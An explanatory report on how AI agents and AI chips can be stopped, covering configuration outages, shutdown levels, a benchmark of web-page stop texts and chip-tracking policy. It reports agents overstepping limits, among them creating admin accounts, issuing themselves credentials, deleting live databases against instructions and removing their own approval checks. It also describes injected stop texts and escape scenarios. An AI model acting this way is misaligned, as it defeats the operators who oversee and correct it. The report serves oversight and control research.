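*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, still favours kill switches. It argues that systems will behave unexpectedly, so staff are better off with more ways to change them while they run. That seems right, and after the November outage Cloudflare itself had planned to add more global kill switches. But disabling the testing tool was not an emergency. If staff had first used the switch on a few servers, they would probably have found the error after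 only a small number of requests failed.

*Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan Cloudflare published that December, reports that in both outages security controls also kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Some internal tools depended on services that had failed. An operator could have a working stop command but be unable to log in to the system that sends it.

The recovery plan led to a further outage. The plan included automating risky manual steps, such as removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. On 20 February 2026, a new cleanup task was supposed to request the list of addresses awaiting deletion, but because of a bug it received the full list and started deleting everything on it. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that the task withdrew about 1,100 address blocks in 50 minutes, a quarter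 of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. An engineer then stopped the task and disabled its regular schedule so that it would not run again. Restoring the last addresses took more than four hours after that.

Cloudflare had tested what happened when customers made such changes themselves, but not when a program made them without anyone asking. This gap is likely to matter for AI agents too.

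### AI agents that write configuration

In all of these cases, people wrote the configuration or the program that generated it. AI agents now write configuration too, sometimes including their own permissions. For example, OpenAI's test agents created an administrator account before the Hugging Face intrusion.

Desired-state automation can undo an agent's changes to its own settings or spread them, depending on where the agent makes them. Suppose the booking agent raises its own refund limit on a live server. A self-healing loop that covers the setting will restore the approved limit. But if the agent can edit the declared target in Git, the same loop will install the new limit on every server. The agent could also edit the target to give itself another tool or raise the number of its copies from ten to a hundred. Keeping an agent off the servers therefore restricts it very little if it can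 change the declared target without approval.

Some documented cases involve coding agents. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that one such agent, GitHub Copilot, could edit the file that determined whether it had to ask its user before running commands, so it could remove that requirement itself. Microsoft fixed this the same month.

An instruction is an even weaker safeguard. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it not to make any changes. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, a restriction that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

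Responsibility for these failures is sometimes disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and recreated a live environment the previous December, interrupting one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours. Amazon blamed human error, saying that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Even on that account, the agent acted with permissions that nobody had meant it to have. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

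The most direct protection is to keep certain settings where the agent can't change them. These should include its permissions, its spending limits, the number of its copies and the configuration of its monitors. The agent can still propose a change, but a person with a separate credential has to apply it.

### What the checks cost

Two-person approval means that whoever writes a change can't also approve it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the eight servers could have averted Knight's losses. AI agents may propose more changes than people can review carefully. If agents propose 200 changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes more than 33 hours of work a day. People will either skim the changes or examine only some of them.

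Cloudflare's AI reviewers compare new code with a set of internal rules and require additional human review when the code seems to depart from them, according to the company's May report on the completed recovery programme (Cloudflare, 2026). This saves people's time, but if the AI misses a violation, the code won't get the additional review.

Staged rollout limits the damage from mistakes that reviewers miss. The operator applies a change to a few machines, checks that they are still healthy, and then continues to the rest. With automatic rollback, software restores the previous version if the checks fail. Cloudflare already did both for software, and has built a system called Snapstone to do the same for configuration changes. It says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. Cloudflare is assessing its own work, but the reasoning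 is plausible, since both global outages depended on a change reaching the whole network within seconds.

Staging delays urgent changes. Suppose the travel agency has 100 servers and applies each change to one server first, to ten servers after ten minutes, and to all 100 after twenty. If it takes five minutes to detect and reverse a bad change, an instant release causes 500 server-minutes of failure and a staged one causes five. But if the change corrects a fault already on every server, staging leaves 99 servers faulty for the first ten minutes and 90 for the next ten, which adds 1,890 server-minutes of failure.

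The delay does little harm for most changes. Cloudflare acknowledges in its plan that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. A stop order is one of the exceptions, so an operator should have a fast route for it that staff don't use for routine changes. The operator can test that route in stages beforehand, on one server and then on ten, so that it can skip the stages in an emergency.

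Automatic rollback also needs a measurement that can detect the fault. A crashed server returns errors, but an agent that pays the wrong refunds may return none. In the November outage, customers on Cloudflare's older software saw no errors, but the bot detector gave all their traffic a score of zero, so sites that used the scores to block bots could turn away real visitors. The booking agent's health check would have to include figures such as the amount refunded per hour.

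Another option is to limit how much automation can change before a person reviews it. After the February outage, Tuber and Trumic announced plans for a circuit breaker, a control that halts changes when they are too fast or too broad. If the cleanup task had needed approval after its first 50 deletions, it would have withdrawn 50 address blocks instead of 1,100. The agency could set a similar limit on how many servers or permissions an agent may change in an hour. An agent repairing a widespread fault would also reach the limit and have to wait for someone to approve the rest.

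## Which software parts of an AI system can be stopped, and how?

Limits on automation slow a fault, but someone still has to stop it. Depending on the fault, this may mean cancelling one request, shutting down the whole service or something in between.

All of these stops work because a model can't act by itself. Perez points out that if someone asks a model to send an e-mail, the model only produces a request, and a program with access to the e-mail account has to carry it out. This program is ordinary software, so an operator can close the account or cut the connection whatever the model writes next. An agent that has gained control of the program could interfere with the stop, so the operator should be able to send the stop command from a separate system.

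### Nine levels

The table applies nine levels, from narrowest to widest, to the travel agency's booking agent and its supplier. Developers and vendors rarely publish stop times, so the times are rough estimates that assume the operator has already decided to stop and has the command ready.

| What stops | What the stop does | Time | What keeps running | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Cancels one reply or tool call, such as a refund | Under a second if automatic | The session, which may try again | Approve or repeat the request |
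| One session | Ends one customer's conversation | Seconds | Other sessions on the same copy | Open a new session |
| One tool | Makes the harness refuse every call to, say, the payment service | Seconds to minutes | The agent and its other tools | Turn the tool back on |
| One credential | Makes other services reject a password or key | Seconds to hours | The agent, with its other credentials | Issue a new credential |
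| One agent with its sub-agents | Ends their processes and access | Minutes, or longer if other companies run some sub-agents | Sub-agents that nobody recorded | Start a new copy from the baseline |
| One capability | Blocks one kind of task, such as hacking, for some or all users | Minutes with an existing filter, weeks if engineers have to train one | Everything else, plus requests the filter misses | Relax the filter or approve more users |
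| One model version | Unloads a checkpoint, usually in favour of an older one | Minutes to hours | Derivatives, and copies outside the operator's control | Load the checkpoint again |
| All workloads of a type | Pauses, for example, every evaluation with internet access | Minutes if workloads carry labels, otherwise days | Other types, and anything with a wrong label | Review and restart each workload |
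| The whole service | Closes access for every user | Minutes to hours | Copies elsewhere, and effects outside the service | Reopen in stages |

OpenAI has built an automatic stop for individual tasks into Astra, the first model it has classed as having critical hacking capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. A task that another company's software started through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops, presumably because there may be no user there to review it. OpenAI warns that the classifiers will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

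How quickly a credential can be cancelled depends on how the services that accept it check it. If the payment firm checks every request with the issuer, the agent's next refund will fail. If the firm accepts a signed pass until it expires, an agent with a one-hour pass may keep paying refunds for up to an hour. Five-minute passes would reduce this to five minutes, but the system would have to renew them every few minutes.

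In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular favours giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. If the agent uses that person's credential, the operator can't lock out the agent without also locking out the person.

Some commercial products combine several levels. MuleSoft's switch can halt a request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. JetStream's switch revokes a single agent's access rights, can restore them later, and keeps a timestamped record, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). Both descriptions come from the vendors themselves.

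Stops at the wider levels tend to be much quicker to impose than to reverse. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its Fable model after the US government's order of 12 June 2026. Global access returned 19 days later, on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the method of misuse the government had pointed to. In July, OpenAI paused its most advanced models on research clusters wherever they could run code or use internet tools, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August.

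### Graded responses since 2023

The idea of a graded response to a dangerous model is older than most of these tools. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists 20 measures in five groups: restrictions on who can use the model, how often they can use it, what it can do, and what it can be used for, and shutdown. The shutdown measures include withdrawing the model from the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, destroying it, and barring its return until an independent review approves it.

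They argued for narrower measures on the grounds that a company will hesitate to use a shutdown that breaks its customers' products. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it.

In one scenario, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes AI agents practical for the first time. Journalists discover that agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. In a second scenario, the company shuts out even approved customers, because attackers could take over their accounts and continue from there. A list of exceptions makes a stop less harmful but also gives attackers a way around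 it.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted some measures to take effect automatically, for failures that happen too fast for people to respond, and others to wait for human judgement. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that developers need thresholds for acting and continuous logs to check against those thresholds.

Developers have since built several of these measures. Anthropic released Fable behind filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. OpenAI is limiting Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers at first. It also expects on-call staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes work on ending evaluations automatically when nobody answers such an alert.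 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the eventual goal.

The 2023 list was for models that customers already use. Much of what OpenAI has built since July 2026 applies to training and testing inside the company, which the list hardly covers. OpenAI is also training agents to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. This training may well prevent some incidents, but it is not a shutdown capability, and neither is a stop instruction in the system prompt.

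### What remains after the process ends

If a manager kills a booking agent that is paying false refunds, the process ends, but the agent's payment credential is still valid, so any other program with a copy of it can keep paying refunds. A key that can create new credentials is a bigger problem, because cancelling old credentials does not help until the operator has also replaced the key. In July 2026, agents in one OpenAI evaluation found a signing key left over from earlier activity and used it to issue themselves a new administrator credential.

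The agent may also restart after being stopped. A nightly job might start it at 3 a.m. to send reminders, or desired-state automation might replace the stopped copy within seconds. A sub-agent that it started at another company keeps searching for hotels, and the travel agency has no command to stop it. Perez argues that no company can stop the whole system because several companies each control a part of it.

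Finally, stopping the agent may not prevent or undo all of the harm. It won't bring back customer records the agent has already sent to an outside address, and refunds waiting in the payment firm's queue will still go out unless someone asks the firm to cancel them.

An order of steps that covers these cases could look like this:

1. Cut off access. Cancel the agent's credentials, block its network connections and stop issuing new credentials to it. The process is still in memory but can no longer reach the payment firm.
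2. Save the evidence. Copy the process's memory, the conversation history, the logs, the configuration and the list of sub-agents to storage that the agent can't reach.
3. Prevent restarts. Disable scheduled jobs and set the number of copies to zero at the highest layer that controls it.
4. End whatever is still running, including sub-agents, and ask other companies to stop those on their machines.
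5. Deal with what has left the system. Cancel queued payments, replace every password and key the agent could have read, and warn the people whose data it sent out.
6. Verify the stop.

The manager should cut off access first because copying the memory can take minutes, and the agent would keep paying refunds during that time. The memory has to be copied before the process is killed, because killing the process erases it. If the agent can still do damage without a network, for example by deleting files on its own machine, the manager should kill it at once and accept the loss of evidence. The harness should therefore send its logs to separate storage continuously, so that investigators depend less on the memory copy.

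Preserving evidence can be worth the trouble. In July 2026, files that responders had preserved helped OpenAI connect its own agents with the Hugging Face intrusion. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga comments on commercial switches in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He thinks stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop in time and "proving afterward what it did".

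### Hard and sequenced stops

A hard stop ends everything at once, like a category 0 machine stop, while a sequenced stop shuts a system down in a fixed order. Perez explains that chemical plants need sequenced stops because they hold material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas.

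Engineers therefore design the sequence in advance and divide the protection into layers. An alarm first gives the operator a chance to respond. If a measurement crosses a set threshold, sensors and control logic close the shutdown valves automatically. Relief valves and physical containment handle what the first two layers don't stop. In a common design, a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state, so a broken cable causes an unnecessary shutdown instead of an uncontrolled reaction. Short-lived credentials could do the same for an AI agent. If the control system that renews them fails, the agent loses access within minutes.

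An AI agent holds unfinished tasks where a plant holds heat and pressure. Suppose each booking takes 60 seconds, and 15 of those seconds fall between charging the customer and reserving the seat. If 40 customers are booking when the manager orders a hard stop, the expected number who have paid for a flight that doesn't exist is:

40 × 15 ÷ 60 = 10

In a sequenced stop, the harness would refuse new payments, wait up to 15 seconds for reservations that customers have already paid for to finish, and then end the processes. But if the agent is paying a false €100 refund every second, a full 15-second wait would cost €1,500.

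The manager can stop different parts of the agent in different ways. Disabling the refund tool immediately and letting the bookings finish would avoid both losses, if the bookings are sound. If they aren't, or if nobody knows what the agent is doing, a hard stop is probably safer, and staff can repair the ten bookings by hand. To do that, they need a log in which the harness records each step before and after carrying it out. Staff can start with any booking that has a "charging customer" entry but no matching entry for the reservation.

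Some effects are harder to repair. In one of Perez's hypothetical scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down after the agent stops, and their output takes days to return.

Attackers can also target the equipment that carries out a stop. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers responsible for safe shutdown. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The same could happen to an AI system's shutdown software, which is another reason to keep it separate.

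### Checking that the system has stopped

A "stop successful" message on a control screen may mean only that a server accepted the command. Staff therefore have to count the processes on the machines, search for the checkpoint's hash, and check outside evidence such as the payment firm's log. They can also try the cancelled credential, which should now fail.

Where a switch acts determines what its log can show. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a switch that stops an agent, prevents it from restarting on selected machines and blocks it from the company's network. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, the stop initially works only at the gateway, a checkpoint for the agent's traffic, and will later work on the agent's own machine. After a stop at the gateway, the process may still be running even though the gateway's log shows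 no activity.

Silence is also weak evidence if an agent is rarely active. Suppose a forgotten copy acts at random, on average once every six hours. The probability that it does nothing for *t* hours although it is still running is:

P(silence) = e^(−*t*/6)

After one quiet hour, the probability is still 85%, so the manager has learned very little. It falls to 5% after about 18 quiet hours. A copy that runs on a schedule doesn't act at random, so staff have to wait until the next scheduled time has passed. The leftover checkpoint carried little traffic, and OpenAI found it on 29 July, six days after staff had reported that all workloads from that model family were shut down.

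### Stops by people without access to the system

The owner of a website that a misbehaving agent visits can only block the agent from that site. After Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems in July 2026, the agents kept running at OpenAI.

Lee and colleagues examined whether an outsider can stop an AI agent. They distinguish an internal kill switch, which changes the agent itself and needs privileged access to it, from an external one, which works only through what the agent encounters. They tested external switches made of web page text intended to make an agent abandon a harmful task when it reads them.

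The KILLBENCH benchmark contains 550 prompts that ask for harmful tasks in eight categories, such as collecting personal data, harassing people or scanning a website for weaknesses. Four kinds of web agent received these prompts: an ordinary one, one that also looks at images, one with instructions to ignore stop signals, and one with its safety training removed. The stop text always appeared on the second page the agent opened, so the results show how often agents stop after reading it. On a real website, some agents would never come across the text.

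Lee and colleagues compared four texts. The first was a plain command to halt, and the second was a legal notice citing computer-crime laws. The third was a string of characters that software had optimised on a small model to trigger a refusal. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate. To measure selectivity, they also tested GPT-5.2 on 250 legitimate tasks, using pages that contained the same texts.

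Some agents refuse a harmful task before they see any stop text, so the main measure, the halt rate, excludes their runs. If 20 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 40 halt as soon as they read the text, the halt rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted (average) | Legitimate tasks completed (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
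| Command to halt | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard halted 98% of runs by an image-reading agent built on Grok-4.3. Across all four stop texts, the average halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 but only 8.9% for Gemma4. Without any stop text, Gemma4 completed 99.5% of the harmful tasks. When an agent was instructed to ignore stop signals, AutoGuard's halt rate fell to 16.4% and the plain command's to 7.7%. The legal notice halted only 0.16% of runs by the agent without safety training, while AutoGuard still halted 39%.

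The loss of legitimate work is the more serious problem for a website. Suppose 1,000 agents built on GPT-5.2 visit, and ten of them are malicious. AutoGuard halted about half of this model's harmful runs, so it would stop around five of the ten. It would also reduce the number of legitimate agents that complete their task from about 779 of 990 to 218, a loss of 561. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where agents can do most harm, such as payment pages and bulk downloads. This would affect fewer agents, but a travel agency's legitimate customers also need the payment page.

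Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested legitimate tasks on a single model. They measured whether agents halted, but not whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded. The results probably support the modest claim that text on a page can stop some agents, but that nobody should rely on it against an operator who wants the agent to continue.

Stop texts also conflict with developers' efforts to make agents ignore instructions that attackers hide in web pages to take them over. An agent that ignores all instructions in web pages will ignore a stop text too. Obeying unverified instructions can also be dangerous. Perez reports a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's. Lee and colleagues therefore regard stop texts as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated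 channel for telling agents what they may do. Such a channel would let an agent distinguish real instructions from an attacker's, but the agent, or the company running it, would still have to honour the website's instructions.

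## Can AI hardware be tracked and switched off?

An operator that can't stop an agent through software can still cut the power to the machine it is running on, provided the operator knows which machine that is and controls it. This is usually the case in the operator's own data centre. Once chips have been sold, their maker can at best check where some of them are. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, denies that its products contain kill switches.

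### Stopping chips inside a data centre

Suppose the developer of the travel agency's model has a hall with 50 racks. Each rack holds four servers, and each server has eight accelerator chips, for a total of 1,600 chips. One copy of the model, running on a single chip, has gone wrong, and staff can act at five points.

| Where the stop acts | What staff need | Chips affected | What else it affects |
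|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware and driver | Administrator access to a server that still responds | 1 | Jobs that share the chip or wait for its results |
| Management controller | Access to a separate management network | 8 | Every job on the server |
| Network switch | Administrator access to the switch | 8, which keep running | The server's logging and remote storage |
| Rack power distribution | Outlets that staff can switch remotely, on every feed | 32 | The rack's own network equipment |
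| Hall power | Someone at the breakers, or the building's control system | 1,600 | All customers, and possibly the cooling |

The management controller is probably the most useful of these. It is a small separate computer inside the server, usually with its own network connection, and it keeps working even if the main operating system crashes or an intruder takes over that system. Anyone who steals the controller's password can also switch off the server, so programs running on the chips should not be able to reach the management network.

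Closing a port on the network switch isolates a server without stopping it, so its memory stays intact for investigators. But large clusters often have a second, faster network between the chips, so staff have to close the ports on both networks.

Backup supplies and shared circuits complicate cutting the power. Servers usually draw from at least two feeds in case one fails, so staff have to cut them all. If they disconnect the hall from the grid, batteries and then generators take over. Opening a breaker that also supplies the cooling pumps could overheat machines that are still running.

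Desired-state automation may also restart the booking agent on another server after a power cut, so staff should set the target to zero before cutting the power, as with any other stop. In a large training run, however, the chips usually wait for one another after each step, so switching off one server can halt work on thousands of chips until the job restarts from a saved checkpoint.

### Registers, inspections and location checks

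A chipmaker or a government has none of these controls over chips in somebody else's building, and it has to find them first. Finding them has become a political question because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions.

The simplest tool is a chip register, which lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. The original version of the Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would have let the Commerce Department keep such a record for exported chips, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A register entry shows only what somebody reported at the time. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains that a shell company often imports chips legally into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and then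 disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A register that lists only the first buyer would not show such a transfer.

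Inspectors can check a register by counting the chips in a building, but the count holds only for that day. A refusal to let them in can also be informative. Huang told the senators Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, after some inspections of shipments were blocked. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

Location checks are cheaper to repeat. In the method Grunewald describes, a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds:

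distance from the server ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

Suppose the register lists a chip as being in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A reply after 6 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Kuala Lumpur over a slow connection.

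A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check but can't make it arrive faster than a signal can travel. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the computer that contacted it, unless somebody has extracted the chip's secret key and is answering from another machine. A slow reply is only a reason to inspect, and so is no reply, because the chip may be offline.

### What attestation proves

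A location check relies on attestation, a process that proves the chip's identity. Nvidia offers it in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. Software on the server measures the chip's firmware, the basic software built into the device. The system signs these measurements with a certificate stored on the chip, and a remote Nvidia service compares them with reference values from when the firmware was built. The check runs daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail.

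Passing attestation shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. It doesn't identify the model running on the chip, so the check would not have detected the travel agency's forgotten thirteenth booking agent. The service supports attestation on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper generation. The software can only read data, so an operator that finds a problem has to stop the chip by other means.

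Nvidia presented the service in December 2025 as an option for customers who wanted to monitor temperatures, power use and faults. On 30 November 2026 it announced that AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use the service, so that export officials can audit them. By then the service covered more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). The service estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

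A provider planning to divert chips can leave the software off those machines, and the only way to notice would be to compare the chips that report with the chips Nvidia shipped. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but it hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rules or what the penalties are, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

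### Licences and limits inside the chip

A shutdown command has to reach the chip, and a smuggled chip may never go online. A licence avoids this problem because the chip works normally only while it holds a valid one, and stops or slows down when the licence runs out. The licence is a small file signed by whoever has the authority to issue it.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made an early case for such functions in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that much of the technology was already in use. Phones, for example, block unauthorised programs, and Google checks remotely whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centres. But an owner who wants to defeat a licence can physically attack the chip, so AI chips need stronger protection than most existing devices have.

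A chip with a remote licence contacts a licence server at intervals. An offline licence is a file that the owner obtains separately and loads, so the chip can stay disconnected but must track for itself when the licence is used up. The chip could count its calculations, which is probably safer than relying on an ordinary clock that the owner can set back.

A licence is a poor substitute for an emergency stop because chips keep running until it expires. Shorter licences reduce this delay but make outages more disruptive. Suppose 10,000 chips hold 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and each chip renews only when its licence expires. If the issuer stops renewing, half of the chips are still running after 15 days. With one-day licences, half stop within 12 hours. But if the issuer's service then fails for six hours, 2,500 chips stop unnecessarily, compared with about 83 under 30-day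 licences. Earlier renewal would prevent many of these unwanted stops, but chips would then run longer after a real shutdown order.

Another idea is to limit how many chips can work together. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. Chips could be designed to block fast connections to any chip outside a fixed group of, say, 64. This would hinder large training runs, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running a finished model that fits on eight chips.

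Later designs are meant to make the licence check harder to remove. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes placing thousands of separate licence checkers throughout each future chip, so that an attacker can't disable the check by altering one circuit. Attestation is already in commercial products, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100. As far as is publicly known, expiring licences and fixed groups for AI chips are still proposals.

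A provider that rents out computing power instead of selling the hardware can cut off a customer without a switch built into the chip, because it can close the customer's account at any time. Schneider, Patel and Nanos, in *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, discuss renting to Chinese firms as a kill switch of this kind. Whether anyone uses it depends on who owns the data centre and which government can give the owner orders.

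### What a coordinated halt would need

Governments would also need most of these tools if they decided to halt dangerous AI work altogether. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list what such a halt would require in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and think governments should prepare for a halt because advanced AI could escape human control or help people commit mass murder.

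They sort 35 measures into six groups and grade how ready the technology is. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means a measure lacks even a working prototype and important parts are still undefined.

| Group | One of its measures | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Regular inspections of data centres | 3 | 1 | 1 |
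| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new chip factories | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of computing | Kill switches and connection limits at data centres | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Other monitoring | Protected channels for whistleblowers | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Limits on proliferation | Securing model weights against theft | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Research | Banning certain work on algorithms | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Which measures matter for a halt depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. If not, governments can concentrate on restricting training. If so, they have to control inference (running finished models) and perhaps also post-training (further training that adapts them).

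Barnett and colleagues apply the list to five plans, two of them their own. In "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after serious harm. They first respond to the emergency, then monitor computing worldwide, either shutting chips off or permitting only verified workloads. A "Chip Production Moratorium" would stop factories from making new AI chips but leave existing chips running. Rival states could verify the moratorium fairly easily, because there are only dozens of advanced factories, all large and hard to hide. All five plans need substantial control over chips, through tracking, monitoring or manufacturing.

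An appendix covers emergencies such as an AI system operating outside human control or carrying out a large cyberattack. Authorities would first have to find the machines it runs on, for example from its internet address. They would also try to stop it from spreading, with strict identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online job platforms. Circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains would limit the damage in the meantime. Barnett and colleagues think shutdown would be relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres, but may be impossible if copies are scattered across personal computers.

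The gaps are mostly in the hardware. Eight measures get a low grade, including location tracking built into chips, enforcement of usage rules by chips, and ways to verify that new chips contain the required mechanisms. Software monitoring also gets a low grade, and Barnett and colleagues note that it may be easier to subvert than other methods. Switches and monitoring at the data-centre level get a high grade.

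These grades are three people's preliminary estimates. A high grade doesn't mean that anyone would accept the measure, since espionage and the tracking of leading researchers also get high grades. The low grade for location tracking looks too harsh after the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's announcement, but it still seems fair if it refers to tracking that can withstand an owner with physical access to the chip.

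The case for building switches into chips early is strong, because nobody can add a hardware switch to a chip after it has left the factory. According to a 2025 forecast, the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had contained a switch from the start of that period, chips without one would provide only a tenth of the total by the end. If manufacturers began two years later, none of the chips in use at that point would have a switch.

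### The dispute over switches in chips

Nvidia opposes off-switches in chips. It made its case in August 2025, after China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for Chinese data centres. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the reply, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

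Nvidia's reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls such switches a gift to hackers. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, and an attacker who learned to trigger a built-in switch could disable these systems. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip from the US National Security Agency that gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the backdoor damaged users' trust.

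Supporters such as Aarne, Fist and Withers argue that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. Buyers could know about a licence in advance, and outside experts could examine its design. Licensing could also apply only to data-centre chips, so that a fault in the system would not switch off a hospital's scanner. This answers part of Nvidia's case against secret backdoors and switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent.

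Even with a fully public design, whoever holds the key that signs licences can stop every chip by refusing to sign. An attacker who steals the key could issue licences to smuggled chips, and one who disables the licence server could cause the same shutdown as a government order. Requiring several independent parties to sign reduces the risk of theft but creates more ways for a renewal to fail.

Small error rates also add up across a large cluster. Suppose a licence check wrongly blocks a chip with a probability of 0.01% a day, and a training job needs 10,000 chips at once. The probability of at least one false stop on a given day is:

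1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

Engineers could reduce the effect of this with spare chips or a grace period before a chip stops, though a chip that had lost its licence for good reason would also keep running during that period.

The objection about political power is harder to answer with engineering. A government that controls the licences could cut off an allied country's companies during a trade dispute. Nvidia compares a built-in switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. China's suspicion of the H20 suggests that foreign buyers take this possibility seriously, even when the maker denies that a switch exists. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government authority, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures.

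Supporters' case is therefore strongest for narrow functions. Someone who compromises a location check learns where chips are but can't turn them off. Nvidia requires location checks from some customers but has given no sign of accepting an off-switch.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, and it has become weaker since its introduction. The original text, *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

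The committee's version allows a year and requires a "chip security mechanism", which may be software, hardware or a physical measure. The options include checking location by signal and periodically auditing the buyer's site, so the Act could take effect without any chip reporting its location. Commerce may also waive some of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

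Audits also work badly if the owner knows when they will happen. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move smuggled chips elsewhere before the inspectors arrive. Rehman says she has no legal training, but this objection doesn't depend on it.

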